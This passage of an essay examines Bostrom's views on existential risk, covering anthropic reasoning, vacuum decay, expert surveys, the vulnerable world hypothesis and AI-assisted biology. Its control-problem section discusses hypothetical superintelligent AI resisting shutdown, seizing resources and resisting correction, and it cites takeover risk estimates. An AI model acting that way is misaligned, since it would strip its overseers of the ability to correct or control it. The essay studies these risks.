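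If they are right, the effect weakens Bostrom's reason for ranking natural risks low, because nature would be more dangerous than it looks. The effect has no bearing on the risks from new technology.

But they are probably wrong. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the figure of 5.5 describes the record that survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate, whereas we have the record and need to estimate the rate from it.

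Suppose, for example, that the record shows one eruption in eleven periods, and the true chance per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among planets whose inhabitants survived all eleven periods, such a record is about four times as likely at the higher rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But the survivors also know that they survived, which was about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the record and their survival favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. You get the same ratio if you ignore survival and treat the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses.

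Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. She would still be there if everyone on Earth had died, so no selection effect applies to her. If she sees that the Earth has gone a very long time without a fatal eruption, she should conclude that such eruptions are rare. Her contemporary on Earth, Jack, knows all the same facts about eruptions. They differ only in who they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

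The fishing net analogy can mislead us here, because in the usual story the size of the net is no evidence about the fish. Thomas changes the story so that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. A net that catches only big fish is then good evidence that there are no small ones. Our existence is like this second net, since it is some evidence about the dangers we came through.

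In a comment on Rose's 2024 forum post of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden showed that a small shadow can remain under the self-sampling assumption. Suppose the risk of extinction per period is initially equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and humanity survives one of two possible periods. With only one inhabited planet, the probability of the higher risk falls to about 36% under both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumption, whereas the strongest form of the shadow would keep it at 50%. With two planets, the self-sampling assumption gives 38.5%. Another commenter attributed the small increase to the doomsday argument, and Finnveden doubts that any sizeable shadow exists.

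The upper limits on the risk of natural extinction hold up even if our own survival biases the evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered the possibility that humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, this raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow that development usually is. If extinction were very likely, most of the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history, but ours is long. The bias becomes serious only if developing science quickly was practically impossible, which they find implausible, and Thomas argues that there is no bias even then.

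### Vacuum decay and the age of the Earth

Bostrom tells Andersen that he and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to get around the selection effect for one risk, vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state. A bubble of the new state would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning. Some people feared that particle accelerators might trigger vacuum decay. The standard reassurance was that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time and the Earth is still here.

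Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, thought the Earth's survival proved nothing about the odds, because we would find the Earth intact however often catastrophes happened elsewhere. They instead looked at when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike on average once every *τ* years, the chance that a region of space escapes for *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*). When *τ* is short, few regions last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. They found that an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours if *τ* were below 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1% chance if it were below 1.1 billion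 years.

They therefore state their bound as at most one such catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. Natural collisions should trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. The bound doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered microbes, which they say are still cause for worry.

The short version of the paper came out in *Nature* on 8 December 2005. Eight days later, the physicist Adrian Kent posted a reply titled *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005). He argued that frequent catastrophes don't imply that most civilizations would arise early. Suppose that each catastrophe destroys a single planet. A planet can't be destroyed before it forms, so its chance of lasting until observers evolve depends on how long evolution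 takes, and is the same for early and late planets. The date of the Earth's formation is then evidence about *τ* only if a catastrophe could also have stopped the Earth from forming.

Vacuum decay would do that, because it would ruin the whole region of space. So the inference works for the example Bostrom gives Andersen, but not for an event that turns only one planet into a black hole or "strange matter". The *Nature* paper appeared too early to answer Kent, but its supplement has a separate argument for such cases, which is that no other planet in our solar system has suffered this fate. That is decent evidence, since we would still be here to notice if it had happened to Neptune, for example. If it happened to each planet once per billion years on average, the chance that all seven of our neighbours would have escaped for 4.6 billion years is about 1 in 100 trillion.

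Kent withdrew his reply after two days and said a revised version would follow. Later that month, Tegmark and Bostrom posted a revision of their longer paper, thanking him for spotting loopholes. They conceded his objection and now use the formation date only for vacuum decay, and the ages of planets and stars for the other catastrophes.

If Thomas is right, their extra work was unnecessary. He uses only the fact that vacuum decay hasn't destroyed our part of the universe in 13.7 billion years, and gets a lower limit for *τ* of 4.5 billion years at the 95% confidence level, which is stronger than their limit of 2.5 billion.

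### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument also relies on reasoning about which observers we are likely to be. It concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost all civilizations like ours go extinct before they reach technological maturity.
2. Almost all mature civilizations lose interest in running *ancestor simulations*, which are computer simulations detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious.
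3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

If the first two are false, a fair share of civilizations reach maturity, and a fair share of those run simulations, possibly in astronomical numbers. Even if only one civilization in a thousand ran simulations, a million from each would make a thousand simulated histories for every real one. Almost everyone with experiences like ours would be simulated, so we should think that we are too. Bostrom trusts this argument more than the doomsday argument, perhaps because it only requires treating ourselves as typical of people whose experiences resemble ours, not of everyone who will ever live. *Against Self-Location* rejects both, arguing that we may reasonably be confident that we are not simulated even if most people like us are.

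Bostrom ties the argument to extinction in two ways. If the first proposition is true, we will almost certainly die out before maturity. If the third is true, we face another danger, since whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. The argument doesn't establish which proposition is true, so we can't use it to estimate how likely extinction is. Andersen doubts the second, that mature civilizations lose interest in running simulations, because they would need to have had some interest to begin with. Bostrom replies that plenty of people today would run them if they could, for science, art, entertainment or historical tourism, but that mature civilizations might stop caring. The more likely you think this loss of interest is, the less the argument should worry you.

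## Dangerous technologies and machine superintelligence

Andersen thinks a 10–20% chance of existential catastrophe this century is high, and asks Bostrom what the estimate is based on. Bostrom answers that people are developing very powerful capabilities that nobody has had before, so something could go wrong. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't explain why the chance would be 10–20%.

In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom gives two sources for his 10–20% estimate of existential risk. One is an informal poll at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where the median guess was a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. The other is the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. The review used this assumption to weigh future costs against present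 ones, so it is hardly an expert forecast. Both figures cover only extinction, whereas existential risk also includes permanent tyranny and stagnation.

### The Oxford poll and later estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give the median guess for each danger. (Molecular nanotechnology would build things with atomic precision.)

| Danger before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
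|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only a fortieth as likely to kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would kill a billion people was the same as for extinction, which suggests they thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

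Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating these results with caution. They left out blank answers, though some respondents may have meant zero. They also warn of biases such as unpacking, the tendency to judge something more likely after seeing a list of the ways it could happen. And people who attend a conference on global catastrophes presumably take them more seriously than most people do.

More recent surveys ask different people different questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median AI expert sees a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. If AI progresses slowly, the chance of one caused by AI is 2%. These numbers resemble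 Bostrom's, but a catastrophe on that scale could leave more than seven billion people alive. A closer comparison is the Oxford poll's 5% chance that AI would kill at least a billion people, about 15% of the population in 2008, which falls between the 2026 experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress.

People who work on existential risk tend to give higher figures. A February 2026 survey asked people due to attend a summit on the subject how likely extinction or permanent human disempowerment was by 2100, and the median of the 59 published answers was 25%. That question is closer to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but most respondents already thought these risks deserved their attention.

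Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events, are much less alarmed. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with the tournament's experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate. Their records so far therefore give no reason to trust one group over the other, and skill at forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The 10–20% range was a fair summary of beliefs in Bostrom's field, but it isn't a measurement of the risk.

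### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom explains his worry to Andersen by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a discovery that destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can unpublish a discovery.

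Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball, Bostrom's term for a discovery that leads to disaster. They need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to get, so only a few states have the bomb. If anyone could have made one by baking sand in a microwave oven, Bostrom thinks the discovery would presumably have doomed civilization.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a similar case in detail. It imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realizes that a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but explaining would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a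 few cities had blown up, the state might confiscate glass and batteries, spy on everyone and execute people who kept the materials.

The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and they can't reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of half the world's economic output for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened to cause human extinction. Bostrom considers it an open question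 whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Cheap bombs are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A new weapon might give whoever strikes first such an advantage that two frightened governments both want to attack. Or billions of people might each have an incentive to do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as greenhouse gas emissions would if the climate were far more sensitive.

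Scientists could also make a mistake. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Before a test in 1954, their successors overlooked part of the reaction when they calculated the bomb's yield, which turned out to be 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Bostrom calls it lucky that the error was in the second calculation.

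Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require much stronger global governance and extremely intensive policing. He pictures everyone wearing cameras and microphones around the neck, with computers monitoring for suspicious behaviour. Critics sometimes misread this as a recommendation, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains. Bostrom says he is leaving out most of the arguments against such measures, and in his 2013 paper he had warned that worldwide monitoring could itself lead to permanent tyranny.

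In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, who had written with Bostrom on the doomsday argument, objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that engineers build each technology out of earlier ones, so invention is not random like drawing from an urn. Researchers could therefore map which lines of work lead to dangerous inventions, and society could choose not to develop them. Ćirković compares Bostrom to a driver who despairs over a broken-down car because it has tens of thousands of parts, although a good mechanic knows which ones tend to fail.

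This is a fair criticism of the image, and Bostrom partly concedes it. He suggests giving the balls different textures, so that people get a clue to the colour before they draw. But identifying dangerous inventions in advance would also help malicious people find them, which is Szilard's dilemma again. And some facts, such as how hard it is to build a bomb, can be learned only by doing the physics.

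Ćirković also argues that totalitarian control would create more of the people it is supposed to stop, because oppression radicalizes its victims. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. Even if he is right, the effect might be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would cut the risk from easily used weapons by perhaps 5–10%, since we have little idea whether destroying it would take one such person or thousands. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would add about as little risk. The danger of permanent tyranny is a stronger objection to totalitarian control.

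### Biology first, then AI

When Andersen asks which technology worries him most, Bostrom names biotechnology and synthetic biology in the nearer term and, in the longer run, artificial intelligence once it reaches and then exceeds human abilities. His fear about biology resembles the microwave example. The genetic sequences of some dangerous viruses are public, and he expects machines that turn such data into genetic material to become powerful enough for ordinary people to misuse.

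In 2026 the two dangers overlap, because an AI system might supply the expertise an amateur lacks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others had completed a core set of laboratory tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

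The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect there. The trial is decent evidence that the models of the time didn't turn novices into competent biologists, but we can't infer from it what newer models can do or how much they help people who already have training.

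In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model released in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and has added safeguards. It says the model's remaining weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. These judgments come from the company's own tests and don't show that an amateur could succeed. But amateurs may not be the main concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of such weapons.

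Whether AI has overtaken biology as the larger risk depends on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributes about two thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

### The control problem

Bostrom tells Andersen that his institute is working on the *control problem*, which is how to make sure that a machine more intelligent than people is safe and friendly to humans, if people can one day build one. He thinks Hollywood doesn't help people understand the risk, because it shows a muscular hero with a machine gun fighting off a robot army. If AI does drive humanity extinct, he doesn't expect it to happen through a battle against robots with laser eyes.

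Bostrom thinks a great deal depends on this problem. Andersen asks him about the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they can harness the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Bostrom finds the scale unhelpful because a civilization that could harness its star could probably already spread across the galaxy. He would rather divide history into the periods before and after machine superintelligence.

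His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains how a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. According to what he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except proving a theorem. Bostrom also argues that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which he calls *instrumental convergence*. These include acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because both help achieve most final goals. The theorem-proving machine might therefore resist being shut down and turn much of the Earth into computer hardware.

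Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their servant. They put off working out how to tame it, because finding an owl's egg seems hard enough. He thinks people have to solve the control problem before they build the machine, since a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist correction.

None of this proves that a superintelligence would be hostile. Under the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with harmful goals, but how likely that is depends on how well developers can choose a machine's goals. Instrumental convergence also matters less if the machine's aims are modest. A system whose goal is to find a proof by any means has a reason to seize the world's computers, but one whose goal is only to make a reasonable attempt by Friday may not.

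In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that existing methods depend on people supervising the AI, which they won't be able to do reliably once it is much smarter than they are. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes his statement. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was low. But Anthropic was assessing its own current models, and superintelligence would be a much harder test.

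### How soon?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65% for what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and by "minimal" he means roughly that it can do the mental tasks that people typically can.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The survey asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

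The gap is partly due to different definitions of AGI. The panel defines it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Legg's threshold is much lower. But the panel may also be too cautious. In the same survey, its median expert predicted that the best AI would, by the end of 2026, complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

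Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In 2023, he estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time. He therefore distinguishes a takeover from extinction, though a takeover could well be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

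### Slowing down

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and he also has a practical reason for not relying on slower technological progress. He tells Andersen that slowing it down is "a very hard lever to pull", because economic pressure, curiosity and many institutions all push technology forward.

The worry about stagnation doesn't apply to a temporary pause, and Bostrom supports some restraint. His 2019 paper calls a general halt to invention unrealistic but recommends *differential technological development*, or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if everything will eventually be invented, it helps to develop a vaccine before someone creates the virus it protects against. His 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence also allows for a pause before deployment.

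Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop all development of superintelligence for now. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they argue that even a 5% chance of killing everyone on the planet is far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field of AI immediately. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future people. They also dislike quoting a single probability of doom. One person may give a high number because they think nothing can prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If everyone mistakes the second view for the first, they may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster.

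This is a good reply to Bostrom's remark about the lever, because how hard it is to pull depends partly on how many people think it is worth trying. His nuclear example also suggests that AI may be easier to control than biology. The most advanced models require huge numbers of specialized chips, which are more like enriched uranium than sand, though more efficient methods may reduce the number needed. A pause would still require rival companies and governments to trust or monitor one another, and it would delay AI's benefits, including any cures for people who are ill now.

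Recent events support both sides. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which shows that a government can act quickly against a particular product. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. By September, Anthropic itself had called for "pacing the frontier", but it mentions this in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which announces a model it describes as a major step up from the last one.

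### Vaccines, telescopes and bunkers

Bostrom's other suggestions to Andersen are less contentious. Faster vaccine development would be worthwhile even if extinction were impossible. The Spaceguard project, which tracks asteroids, cost only a couple of million dollars a year at the time, and NASA paid most of it. A bunker with enough food for a decade or more could shelter some survivors of a large impact and would be much cheaper than a colony in space.

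Bostrom thinks more analysis of which risks are largest and what would reduce them should come before all of these. But more funding wouldn't guarantee that analysis. In his 2013 paper, he worries that new money would go mostly to minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, at the expense of superintelligence, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.
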